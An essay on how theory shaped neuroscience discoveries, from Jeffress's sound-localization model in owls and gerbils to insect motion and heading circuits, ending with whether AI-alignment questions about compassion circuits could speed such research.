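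Inhibition, which Jeffress left out, is one candidate. Joris and van der Heijden cite a 1969 anatomical study of the cat as evidence of inhibitory terminals on the cell bodies of MSO neurons, and by 1993 Grothe and Sanes had reported inhibition from both ears. Brand and colleagues did not block this inhibition in living gerbils until 2002. McAlpine and Grothe, who both took part in that experiment, wrote that nobody had previously investigated what the inhibitory inputs contributed to ITD processing.

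That overstates the neglect. Their own reference list includes a 1996 computer model of MSO neurons with both excitation and inhibition, and Joris and van der Heijden cite a 1997 proposal by Batra and colleagues that inhibition could produce internal delays. A direct test was still missing, and the difficulty of recording from the MSO could explain much of the wait for one.

The guinea pig results are better evidence for the critics because they did not depend on recording from the MSO. McAlpine and colleagues recorded from the midbrain, where physiologists had been studying ITD-sensitive neurons since 1966. Nothing obvious about the method would have prevented researchers from comparing best ITDs with preferred frequencies many years earlier, but most studies did not include this comparison. If researchers assumed that every frequency band contained the same range of best ITDs, which was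 part of many later versions of Jeffress's model, they had little reason to check.

Some contrary evidence was also available before 2001. Joris and van der Heijden cite midbrain recordings by Yin and Kuwada from 1983 in which the signals from the two ears differed by a constant phase, which a pure delay line cannot produce. These recordings came five years before Carr and Konishi described the owl's delay lines, but they did not force anyone to abandon the model because convergence in the midbrain might have explained them. McAlpine and colleagues had themselves reported the link between best ITD and preferred frequency in 1996.

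Cats were the main mammal in many of these studies, which suggests a more innocent explanation for the delay. Their best ITDs covered roughly the range their heads produce, which Joris and van der Heijden say fitted the general idea of a system tuned to the relevant directions. Researchers who worked mostly with cats could therefore have accepted Jeffress's model because their data seemed to support it. The discrepancy was much easier to see in guinea pigs, so the choice of animal may have affected how quickly researchers found evidence against the model as well as for it.

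The critics' other example is von Békésy's proposal, which McAlpine and colleagues revived 71 years after he published it, although Starr had put forward a version based on recordings in 1974. Since the revival, *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans* has reported that a two-channel model of this kind accounted for 98% of the variance across eight studies of how people hear sounds in noise. This fit does not prove that the human brain works this way, but it suggests that researchers lost something by neglecting the idea for so long.

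### Was the owl to blame?

Findings in the owl may have helped mislead researchers about mammals. Grothe and Pecka argue that ideas about sound localization in vertebrates rest on a general assumption that birds and mammals inherited the same neural processing. If the two groups evolved it separately, a correct account of the owl could still have led researchers to the wrong conclusion about the cat.

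This is a known danger of choosing specialist animals. *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization* distinguishes between using Krogh's principle to choose the best animal for a question and using it to justify applying the answer to other species. The barn owl's extreme hearing made it an excellent choice for finding out how a brain can measure tiny time differences at high frequencies, but it also makes it doubtful that the answer applies to gerbils.

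The owl's influence can explain only part of the history, though. Goldberg and Brown had found signs of coincidence detection in dogs in 1969, almost twenty years before the owl's delay lines were found. Grothe and Pecka also describe a view, held for several decades, that the auditory system should process space much as the visual system does, starting from an orderly map. So even without Jeffress or the owl, physiologists might have looked for neurons that each represented one direction.

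Abandoning the model sooner would not necessarily have led to the right answer sooner. Later recordings have provided little support for the fast inhibition that McAlpine and Grothe proposed in 2003 as a replacement for delay lines. Their proposal that the brain reads direction from two channels has held up better, but Joris and van der Heijden say several computational studies cast doubt on whether two channels are enough for anything more complicated than a single tone.

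### The value of a model that could fail

Defenders of the model can reply that its specific predictions made it easy to contradict. The guinea pig results were surprising because Jeffress's successors had said where the best ITDs should be. A neuron that fires most at an ITD the animal's head cannot produce is a serious problem, rather than a curiosity, if researchers expect each neuron to represent a direction. Similarly, a best ITD that changes with the frequency of the tone is important mainly because a delay line should keep it constant.

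The contradictions also led researchers to examine several other possible sources of the missing delay, from timed inhibition to the electrical properties of MSO neurons. Leibold and Grothe say the competition among alternative models is far from settled. Most of these models are attempts to answer a question Jeffress posed about what in the brain offsets the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears.

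This reply is persuasive, but it gives the 1948 paper too much credit, because later researchers introduced the assumptions that the guinea pig results most clearly contradict. A testable prediction also saves time only if someone tests it, and physiologists could have made the decisive comparison well before they did.

### What would have happened without the paper?

Each side of the argument depends on a claim about a history in which Jeffress never published his model.

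| Claim | What it requires in a history without the model | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model sped up the owl research | Researchers reach nucleus laminaris in the mid-1980s but take years longer to identify the delay lines | Carr and Konishi's measurements of delay at successive depths fit the model's test closely |
| Other things set the pace | They identify the delay lines at about the same time | The backward search from the map led to nucleus laminaris, and axon tracing had become practical |
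| The model slowed the mammal research | Physiologists compare best ITD with frequency, or revive von Békésy's idea, well before 2001 | Midbrain recordings began in 1966, and Starr proposed a two-population code in 1974 |

Without Jeffress's model, physiologists studying mammals might have paid more attention to the two-population code. But they might also have had no reason to measure best ITDs so carefully, and the example of vision could have misled them into expecting a map anyway. The model may therefore have caused some delay and also prompted the measurements that eventually ended that delay. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

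In the owl research, the model could have contributed most directly between 1984, when the group knew which pathway carried the timing signal, and 1988. Without the model, this four-year stage could have taken considerably longer if nobody had thought to measure delays along the axons. The model could plausibly have saved several years. For it to have saved decades, owl researchers without it would have had to find a map of time differences, know about the unequal axons in the chick, and still fail for decades to connect the two.

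## What happened in other circuits where the theory came first?

Nobody can know how the owl research would have gone without Jeffress's paper, but there are other theory-first circuits, where someone published a specific computational hypothesis before there was evidence of the wiring. Two of the best known are in insects. One detects which way an image is moving across the eye, and the other tracks which way the insect is facing. Theorists proposed the first in 1956 and the second in the mid-1990s, yet researchers identified both in the fruit fly within two years of each other. This suggests that progress depended more on suitable tools than on how long the theory had been available.

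### Detecting motion by delaying and multiplying

A light receptor in an insect's eye responds the same way whichever direction a bright spot crosses it, so the brain has to compare receptors to work out direction. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way to do this, after studying how a walking beetle turned in response to moving patterns.

Their detector takes signals from two neighbouring points in the image. Suppose a spot moving right reaches point A first and point B 50 milliseconds later. The detector delays A's signal by 50 milliseconds and multiplies it by B's. The product is large because both signals are now strong at the same moment. A spot moving left at the same speed reaches B first, so A's delayed signal arrives 100 milliseconds after B's and the product is close to zero. A mirror-image unit delays B's signal instead, and the detector subtracts its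 product from the first. The result is positive for motion to the right and negative for motion to the left.

The scheme resembles Jeffress's, but uses multiplication where his uses coincidence detection. It needs only one delay to tell left from right, while Jeffress's model needs many different delays to measure the size of a time difference.

Suppose the insect sees a moving pattern of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. With a fixed delay, the detector's average output is proportional to

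sin(2πfτ) × sin(2πd/λ)

Here f is the number of bright stripes that pass each second, τ is the delay, d is the distance between the two points and λ is the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The first term depends on how many stripes pass per second and not directly on their speed. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the output is largest at five stripes per second. That is a speed of 100° per second for stripes 20° apart, but 200° per second for stripes 40° apart. If the narrower stripes speed up to 160° per second, the output falls to 59% of its peak. (Hassenstein and Reichardt's version uses a filter that smooths the signal as well as delaying it, so the output falls more gradually.)

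The model predicts that a motion detector can respond less to faster motion. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, attribute the model's great influence to quantitative, counterintuitive predictions like this one. Many studies of behaviour and of large neurons in the fly's brain agreed with the model.

### Half a century to find the cells

In the 1970s physiologists identified neurons in flies that behave like the final, subtracting stage of the detector. Motion in one direction excites them, and motion in the opposite direction inhibits them. But each neuron combines signals from a large part of the visual field, so the detectors themselves had to be earlier in the pathway.

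Anatomists had a nearly complete catalogue of the cells in between, including two types called T4 and T5 that Cajal and Sánchez had drawn long before. These cells send their axons to four layers of the lobula plate. When researchers used a chemical label for active tissue, the layer that was labeled depended on which way the pattern moved. T4 and T5 were therefore the main candidates for the motion detector, but they were too small to record from easily with electrodes. Borst and colleagues call the detector the "holy grail of fly motion vision" and report "only little progress for many decades".

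Genetic tools for the fruit fly ended the wait. Researchers cross two lines of flies, one that determines which type of cell is targeted and one that determines what those cells produce. The product can be a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, or one that stops the cell from sending signals. *A directional tuning map of Drosophila elementary motion detectors* (Maisak, Haag and colleagues, 2013) used these tools to record from T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type had four subtypes, for motion up, down, forwards and backwards, and each subtype sent its axons to a different layer.

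Silencing both T4 and T5 cells abolished the large neurons' responses to motion and stopped flies from turning to follow a moving pattern. Silencing only T4 abolished the responses to bright edges, and silencing only T5 abolished those to dark edges. This is much stronger causal evidence than researchers have for the owl's nucleus laminaris.

Researchers could have found T4 and T5 from anatomy and activity labelling without the model, but it influenced what they did next. vision-research.eu's *Motional layers in the brain* (2013) reports that the team wanted to find the neurons that supply T4 and T5, because Reichardt's scheme requires a delay between their signals. By 2019 another group had used electron microscopy to identify these neurons, and recordings had shown that some respond more slowly than others.

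### What did the motion theory get right?

The theory's general scheme was right. T4 and T5 cells compare signals from neighbouring points, the signals have different time courses, and the cells do more than add them together. Many of the details differ from the theory.

One difference is in how the cells favour one direction. Hassenstein and Reichardt's multiplication strengthens the response to motion in the preferred direction. To explain their recordings from the rabbit's retina, Horace Barlow and William Levick had proposed instead that a delayed signal cancels the response to motion in the opposite direction. Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, tested both ideas by stimulating neighbouring points in the fly's eye one after the other and comparing the response with the sum of the responses to each point alone.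 A response larger than the sum would indicate strengthening, and a smaller one cancelling.

All the subtypes of T4 and T5 showed both strengthening and cancelling, on opposite sides of the area of the image to which each cell responds. But when Haag and colleagues used dark spots 5° across, the T5 cells they tested showed cancelling and almost no strengthening. With 8° spots, the same cells showed both. An experimenter who used only the smaller spots would have concluded that Barlow and Levick were right and Hassenstein and Reichardt were wrong.

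The subtraction also happens in a different place. The 1956 model subtracts the signals for the two directions at every point in the image, while the fly subtracts them as large neurons combine signals from across the image. T4 and T5 excite these large neurons directly and also excite inhibitory cells, which suppress the large neurons that prefer the opposite direction.

The subtraction also seems to serve a different purpose from the one theorists proposed. They thought it made up for poor selectivity in each half of the detector, but T4 and T5 are already highly selective. When experimenters silenced the inhibitory cells, the large neurons began responding to patterns containing motion in opposite directions, such as the expanding view an insect gets as it flies forwards. The subtraction probably helps the fly distinguish these patterns from those produced by turning.

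The model may also have misled researchers about how motion detectors handle bright and dark signals. People and flies perceive motion in reverse when a moving pattern swaps light and dark at each step. The original model produces this illusion by multiplying bright and dark signals together, so researchers took the illusion as evidence that the real detector combines them too. Simulations and silencing experiments later showed that separate bright and dark pathways could produce the same reversal. However, a more recent study found that the two kinds of signal do interact in T4 and T5, but not by multiplication.

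The model needs two inputs, but each T4 or T5 cell receives signals from at least seven or eight types of cell, and in 2019 Borst and colleagues could not say why. It was also unclear how the cells strengthen a signal. Calcium recordings showed strengthening, but two studies of the cells' voltage did not, so it may arise only when the cell converts voltage into a calcium signal.

### A ring that remembers a heading

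The second theory concerns an animal's sense of direction. Rats have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular way. Physiologists discovered these cells before the theory appeared, so it did not predict them. William Skaggs and colleagues in 1995 and Kechen Zhang in 1996 asked what wiring could produce them.

Their answer was a ring attractor. Imagine head-direction cells arranged in a circle according to the heading each prefers. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, and cells with very different preferences inhibit one another. One common version sets the strength of the connection between two cells to

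J_I + J_E cos(θ)

where θ is the angle between their preferred headings, J_E sets the strength of the part that varies with angle, and J_I is a negative number that adds inhibition everywhere. With J_E = 4 and J_I = −2, for example, the strength is +2 between cells with the same preference, 0 at 60°, −4 at 120° and −6 at 180°.

These connections produce a single bump of activity, because active cells excite their neighbours and suppress the rest of the ring. The bump can stay in place after the input ends, so the ring stores the heading. The theory adds two more sets of cells to update the heading, one active during left turns and the other during right turns. Each set sends its signals one step around the ring, which moves the bump in the corresponding direction.

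In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported a bump of this kind in a ring-shaped structure in the fruit fly's brain. The bump followed the fly's heading as the fly walked on a floating ball, even in the dark. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that later work identified cells that shift the bump much as the theory proposed.

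The theory's clearest error was the assumption that a precise ring attractor needs a very large number of neurons. In a large network, the bump behaves like a ball on a flat circular track and stays wherever it stops. In a small network, the track should have dips, so the bump would roll into the nearest one and the animal would misremember its heading. The bump would also fail to move during slow turns, because a small push wouldn't get it out of a dip.

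The fly's ring is small, and its wiring simplifies to eight repeating units, according to *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (Pisokas, Heinze and Webb, 2020). Yet when Noorman and colleagues recorded from flies walking in darkness, the bump usually stayed in place during pauses, with no sign that it settled in particular positions more than others. In several flies it also followed slow turns accurately. The researchers then showed mathematically that a network of N neurons has N − 3 values of J_E that make the track completely flat. For six neurons, they are 2.4, 4 and 12.

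Small networks can be this precise, but they are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the strength of their connections. The new mathematics came after the fly data, so it explains the fly's accuracy but did not predict it. Performance also varied between flies, possibly because walking on a ball is an imperfect substitute for normal walking.

The theory also left some details of the wiring open. Pisokas and colleagues compared the fly with the desert locust and found that both circuits can work as ring attractors, even though inhibition is uniform around the fly's ring and weaker between neighbours in the locust's. In their simulations, the fly's circuit responded faster to turns, while the locust's was less affected by noise.

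Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found another variant in young fish. A typical fish had about 74 neurons in a ring, and a bump of activity rotated around the ring as the fish made swimming movements to one side. These neurons are inhibitory, and their connections suggest that they stabilize the bump by inhibiting one another.

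The theory of head-direction cells was about rats, but Noorman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet been able to measure the connections between these cells in mammals. Similarly, Jeffress wanted to explain human hearing, but the best evidence for his circuit comes from the barn owl.

### Comparing the three searches

| Circuit | Theory | Evidence for the circuit | Gap (years) | Tools that made it possible | What the theory got wrong or left out |
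|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn owl, sound timing | 1948 | 1988 | 40 | Tracing axons and recording impulses along them | Inhibition; how the brain resolves ambiguous directions |
| Fruit fly, visual motion | 1956 | 2013 | 57 | Genetic targeting of cell types, with imaging of their activity | Separate bright and dark pathways; cancelling as well as strengthening; where subtraction occurs; number of inputs |
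| Fruit fly, heading | 1995 | 2015 | 20 | Genetic targeting and imaging in walking flies | Number of neurons needed |

The gaps end at different kinds of findings, so they are not equivalent. The 2013 recordings showed which cells first signal the direction of motion but not how they compute it. Counting until researchers identified those cells' inputs would lengthen the gap to about 63 years. The 2015 recordings showed the bump, but researchers still had to work out the connections that produce it.

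The two fruit fly circuits are the most informative comparison. Their theories appeared 39 years apart, but the circuits were found only two years apart, as we would expect if both discoveries depended on the same new tools. If the age of a theory mattered most, researchers should have found the motion circuit long before the heading circuit. Two examples from one species are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are consistent with the owl's history, in which axon tracing became practical shortly before the discovery.

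A theory could still save time once the tools exist. Researchers studying fly motion knew to look for inputs with different delays, and those studying heading knew to look for cells that shift the bump. But the gaps in the table do not measure the time saved, and neither do the owl's 40 years.

### What can three successes show?

The three theories are in the table because researchers eventually found something like the circuits they described. They could be three of four early theories or three of 300, so the table can't show how often an early theory turns out to be right or how much time researchers spend on wrong ones. Jeffress's model appears as a success for the owl, but a row for the gerbil would look very different.

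Leaving out unfinished searches also makes the gaps look too short. Suppose theorists propose ten circuits in 1990, and researchers find three by 2010 and none of the others by 2026. The average gap for the three is at most 20 years, but the other seven are still unfound after 36 years.

It is hard to establish how many theories to include. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, write that the field has often predicted biological mechanisms decades before experiments confirmed them. Abbott (2008), in *Theoretical Neuroscience Rising*, acknowledges notable examples but says that "postdictions", which explain something already known, are "far more numerous". He defends postdiction as a useful part of science and notes that theorists reject many ideas before anyone tests them. Many failures are therefore never published.

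A fair study would start with theories rather than discoveries. Researchers could collect every proposal published in certain journals before, say, 2000 that was specific enough to test in a real circuit. They would then record whether experiments had supported, contradicted or not yet tested each one, and treat any unfinished search as having lasted at least until now. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a match. For example, the fly's motion circuit is a success if the theory only had to get delay and comparison right, but a partial failure if multiplication and subtraction count too.

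The study would also need a comparison group of circuits that researchers found without a specific theory. Ideally, these would involve similar animals and tools, and time would be counted from when researchers could first record from the relevant cells. Even then, theorists may prefer circuits that already look simple, which would make theory appear more helpful than it is.

### The case for starting with a theory

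Without such a study, much of the debate rests on general arguments. The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* makes a strong case for theory. It argues that neuroscientists who collect data without a hypothesis produce "random walk science", in which each chooses the next experiment based on whatever they did last, so collectively they do not get very far.

Random walks illustrate how large this effect could be. After 100 steps of equal length in random directions, a walker is typically about 10 steps from the start, while one who walks in a straight line is 100 steps away. But a field that follows a wrong theory will move quickly away from the answer, which critics of Jeffress's model say happened in research on mammals.

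The essay's best examples are experiments on dopamine and decision-making that, according to the essay, nobody would have thought of without theory. One 2020 study used a virtual-reality track designed so that two theories of dopamine would make different predictions. The track had little use except to distinguish the theories, so the essay's claim is easier to believe here than a similar claim about the owl research would be.

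Levenstein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of theory. Descriptive theories summarize what happens, mechanistic theories explain how parts produce it, and normative theories explain why a system works as it does, usually by assuming that it serves some goal. Jeffress's model is mechanistic, while the claim that a gerbil's best ITDs are the most informative ones for its head size is normative. A normative theory can be correct without identifying any structure for an anatomist to trace.

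They also argue that a model needs a "translation function", a statement of which part of the model corresponds to which measurement. This helps explain why the 1956 motion model took so long to lead anyone to a cell. It specified operations (a delay, a multiplication and a subtraction) that many arrangements of neurons could perform. By contrast, an anatomist with the right methods could look for Jeffress's delay lines directly.

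### Can a hypothesis hide a discovery?

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) argue that a hypothesis can make scientists overlook other patterns in their data. They gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily step counts of 1,786 people. One group had to test three specific hypotheses and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a waving gorilla.

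Students without a hypothesis were more likely to find the gorilla, with an odds ratio of 4.8. Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in probability. If 30% of the students with a hypothesis had found it, for example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 67% of the others did, just over twice the proportion.

The evidence is also fairly weak. The analysis included only 33 students, and the P value was 0.034, so a few students could have changed the result. The group with hypotheses had more work to do, and some may have skipped the plot because they were short of time or patience. Yanai and Lercher found that this group was more likely to give up early or not start, although that difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21).

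Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody can explore data without some expectation of what might matter. They add that a gorilla is irrelevant to a study of health, just as a gorilla-shaped cloud is irrelevant to a meteorologist, and that a gorilla, unlike a scientific discovery, is something everyone already recognizes. Their own example is gravitational waves, which physicists detected only because they had used a theory to decide what instruments to build.

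Yanai and Lercher, in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, reply that this stretches the word "hypothesis" to cover any expectation, when scientists normally use it for an idea they have set out to test. The gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step in any analysis. They also argue that neither data nor hypotheses come first, since the results of one project suggest the hypothesis for the next.

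The two sides even disagree about a discovery that Denis Noble, one of the critics, worked on. His colleagues had found an electric current in the heart and called it "funny" because it behaved so oddly. Yanai and Lercher describe this as a surprise that came from the data. In *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) answer that the current seemed odd only because it did not fit an existing model of the heartbeat. Both can be true, because a model can make an observation surprising even if nobody set out to test for it. The guinea pig's best ITDs were surprising for the same reason.

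We can learn little from the gorilla experiment about how to find cells like T4 and T5, because the obstacle to finding them was getting the data rather than noticing something in it. The experiment is more relevant to mammalian hearing research before 2001, when most physiologists did not compare best ITDs with preferred frequencies, much like the students who never drew the graph.

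## Could questions posed for AI alignment shorten neuroscience timelines?

Whether hypotheses speed up research matters to some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems consistent with human values, intentions and goals. They need certain answers from neuroscience soon enough to use them in AI, such as how the brain makes people care about one another. A specific question could help neuroscientists find the right circuit sooner, as Jeffress's model may have done in the owl. But compassion lacks several of the features that made sound localization so suitable for study.

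### Why look to the brain?

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) set out a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They point out that people are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and that people cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. AI is less dependable. In The Transmitter, one co-author describes a program that correctly labels a photograph of the co-author's dog as a chihuahua, but confidently labels the dog a microwave after someone adds a little noise that people cannot see.

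People wage war and favour their own groups, so the brain may seem a poor model of safety. Mineault and colleagues therefore want to copy only selected features, such as reliable perception and the capacity for cooperation. That will work only if these features do not depend on the ones that lead to war and favouritism.

The roadmap evaluates eight proposals. The one closest to alignment is to work out the brain's reward functions, the rules it uses to treat some outcomes as good and others as bad. Developers train many AI systems with rewards, and a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour.

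### Can neuroscience keep up with AI?

Mineault and colleagues concede that some of the most useful projects are not yet feasible because neuroscientists lack the tools and data. They estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. The table shows how much each would grow at these rates over seven years, the period in which Mineault and colleagues want to complete their largest projects.

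| | Doubling time | Growth in seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 2.5 times |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | 21 times |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | 340 to 16,000 times |

They think enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would give 11-fold growth. They also want to record brain activity during natural behaviour, build virtual animals with simulated bodies, and simulate the whole mouse cortex. Most of these projects would produce tools or data rather than test a particular hypothesis. That fits the history of the fruit fly circuits, where new tools seem to have mattered more than the age of the theory.

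Recording more neurons does not guarantee understanding. Neuroscientists have studied the primary visual cortex for more than 70 years, yet Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of what it does remains unexplained. Carr and Konishi found the owl's delay lines with far less data because they knew what to measure. A good question can partly make up for a lack of data, and this is the best reason to think alignment research could speed up neuroscience.

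### A hypothesis about compassion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to find the circuits behind human social instincts and perhaps adapt them for AI. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024, last revised in May 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, learns about the world from scratch. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and supplies innate reactions and drives.

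This division creates a puzzle. The cortex can learn to recognize that a friend is upset, but it stores this knowledge as an unlabelled pattern of activity. An innate circuit cannot know in advance which pattern means "upset". Byrnes suggests that the brain solves the problem as follows:

1. When a person pays attention to their own body, certain neurons learn which of the person's concepts goes with their own distress. These neurons learn only at such times.
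2. Seeing or hearing someone else triggers an innate reflex. It draws attention to the other person and, for a fraction of a second, away from the observer's own body.
3. During that moment, the observer's concepts of feelings reflect how the other person seems to feel. If the other person looks upset, the concept of distress becomes active, and the neurons that learned to recognize it respond.
4. Because this response comes during the reflex, the Steering Subsystem treats it as information about someone else.

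The observer's reaction then depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on how important the encounter feels. As a rough formula:

reaction = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent feeling

Suppose friendship runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and distress counts as −1. A friend's distress, with a friendship of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, produces a reaction of −0.4, which is unpleasant. The same distress in an enemy, with a friendship of −0.8, produces +0.4, so the observer enjoys it. The formula simplifies Byrnes's account. For instance, it leaves out his view that an encounter can be unpleasant just because it is too intense.

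Byrnes is fairly confident about the general scheme but describes his circuits for particular instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". In 2026 he withdrew a suggestion about which part of the hypothalamus contains the reflex, and said he was only guessing. Jeffress also changed his mind about where his circuit was, but his model implied how each neuron should respond to a time difference in microseconds. Byrnes's model has no comparable numbers for physiologists to check.

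He does suggest that researchers start by finding the innate circuit that detects faces, then trace its outputs and test whether each target controls the reflex. Konishi's group worked in the opposite direction, from the map of space back towards the ears.

### Comparing the question with sound localization

Five features helped researchers study sound localization in the owl. The table compares them with one question from Byrnes's programme: which circuit makes an observer find another individual's distress unpleasant?

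| Feature | Owl | Another's distress | Does the question have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable input | ITD, in microseconds | Cries, smells and posture, but not how the observer interprets them | Partly |
| Known correct answer | The position of the loudspeaker | No correct amount of discomfort | No |
| Behaviour to score | Angle of the head turn | Helping or avoiding, which can have several motives | Partly |
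| Small brainstem site | Nucleus laminaris | Candidate sites in the hypothalamus and brainstem, with learned inputs from elsewhere | Partly |
| Predictions that could fail | Best ITD equals the difference between two delays | Direction of the reaction, but not its size or timing | Partly |

The input to empathy is hard to control because the relevant part of it is inside the observer. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, the psychologist Claus Lamm noted that social neuroscientists tend to define empathy as feeling someone else's emotional state. An experimenter can play a recorded cry, but cannot set an observer's estimate of someone else's feelings the way Moiseff and Konishi set an ITD.

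A more serious problem is that there is no correct reaction to another animal's distress. An owl locates a sound correctly when it faces the loudspeaker, so experimenters can measure the error in any other head turn. They can also check whether an animal has detected another's distress, because they know which animal they stressed. But a predator can detect distress without being bothered by it, and according to Byrnes, whether a normal reaction is positive or negative depends on whether the two individuals are friends.

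Scientists can score helping, but they cannot tell from the behavior alone what caused it. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats released other rats from restraints only if they felt friendly towards the trapped rats. He concedes that rats could help without his proposed circuit. For example, a contented rat might make a squeak that other rats find innately rewarding, so a rat could help another just to hear it.

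Researchers have made more progress in finding a site. UCLA Health's *Study mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* describes work published in *Nature* that links caring for offspring with comforting distressed peers. According to Colin Wright's newsletter *Brain Lenses* (2026), which appears to cover the same study, the researchers silenced neurons in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, that had been active while the mice cared for their young. The mice then helped a stressed, unrelated adult less often.

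Nobody has done this kind of causal test on individual delay lines in the owl's nucleus laminaris. Byrnes had also named this part of the hypothalamus as a possible location for his reflex, though only because it is often involved in social behaviour. But a mouse might help less because it no longer notices another's distress, no longer finds it unpleasant, or has lost some other motive for helping. So the result narrows the search but doesn't answer the question about distress.

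Byrnes's theory makes some predictions that could fail, but few are precise. One is that social instincts respond to what someone else seems to feel, not directly to what that person sees or thinks. He says this fits everyday experience and also follows from his theory, because the Steering Subsystem can use innate bodily signals such as arousal but cannot use the knowledge that someone is looking at a saxophone. A reader suggested another prediction, that people who saw no faces for months would stop feeling others' pain. Byrnes replied that his theory makes no firm prediction about this, because the learned associations might fade much more slowly.

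A question with all five features can still take a long time to answer. Sound localization in the gerbil also has a measurable input, a correct answer, a behaviour to score and a small brainstem site, and Jeffress's model made predictions about it that failed. Researchers still disagree about where the gerbil's internal delays come from, 78 years after Jeffress's paper. The checklist comes from a success, so it may miss whatever makes other circuits hard to explain.

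### An easier question about rewards

Songbirds offer a more tractable question about how brains learn what to value. A young bird memorizes its tutor's song and compares its own singing with that memory. Mineault and colleagues describe recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These neurons fire in bursts when the bird's song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse.

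Here the input is a sound that researchers can record, the correct answer is the tutor's song, and the behaviour is the bird's own song, which they can score within milliseconds. The question is relevant to alignment because the bird learns a standard from another individual and then rewards itself for meeting it. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people might acquire some of their values in a similar way.

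The disadvantage is that copying a song is very different from caring about someone's distress. Researchers would have to decide how much of the answer applies to human values, and the owl's circuit for locating sounds was a poor guide even to the gerbil's.

### Would the answer arrive in time?

Forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

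The table shows when a search starting in 2026 would end if it took as long as one of the intervals in the history of the barn owl research.

| Interval in the owl research | Length (years) | End date | Before March 2028? | Before 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From separate time and level pathways to delay lines | 4 | 2030 | No | Yes |
| From the map of space to delay lines | 10 | 2036 | No | Yes |
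| From hunting behaviour to delay lines | 30 | 2056 | No | No |
| From Jeffress's paper to delay lines | 40 | 2066 | No | No |

Four years is probably too optimistic an estimate for the question about distress. Konishi's group already knew which pathway carried the timing signal when that interval began, and nobody has separated the pathways for distress as clearly. If 10 years is a better guide, the answer would come well before the experts' median but long after OpenAI's target.

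The two dates describe different events. OpenAI's date is its target for one ability. The institute asked about systems that outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much more demanding standard. Its panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Half of that probability falls before 2050, so an answer that arrived in 2050 would have roughly a 40% chance of being too late.

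AI might also shorten the search. Mineault and colleagues describe "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict how real neurons respond. Researchers can run many simulated experiments on a digital twin at once, then test the most promising results in animals. This would save less time on questions about social behaviour, because researchers must still record from real animals to build and check the model.

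Even a timely answer is useful only if it suits the kind of AI that companies build. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says he is preparing for brain-like AI that learns from a reward function, because he expects progress with large language models to stall before AGI, though he acknowledges that it has not stalled yet. *My research agenda and work* argues that language models with added systems for continuous learning and self-direction are the most likely route to AI powerful enough to take control. In that case, a reward function based on human compassion might be hard to use even if neuroscientists find the circuit in time.

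### Could a sharp question mislead researchers?

Alignment research could help most by drawing attention to how brains represent innate rewards. Mineault and colleagues report surprisingly little work on this subject, compared with a large literature on how brains learn from rewards. Experimenters can use a drop of juice to study learning without asking what makes juice rewarding, but someone who has to choose a reward for an AI cannot avoid that question.

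The work could be worthwhile even if it came too late to help with AI alignment. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that understanding social drives would also help explain personality, mental health and morality.

The danger is that researchers will look for the kind of answer they can use. A small innate circuit would be much easier for an AI developer to copy than years of upbringing in a particular culture, so alignment researchers have a reason to prefer a circuit whether or not the evidence favours one. Neuroscientists looking for a compassion circuit might neglect experiments on how animals learn to care, much as researchers studying mammalian hearing were slow to compare best ITDs with preferred frequencies.

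Collecting more data may not correct the mistake. Mineault and colleagues describe attempts to infer the brain's goals by training artificial networks on different tasks and checking which network best resembles the brain. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. Scores for models of the visual system have barely improved in six years. If very different goals fit the data equally well, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them.

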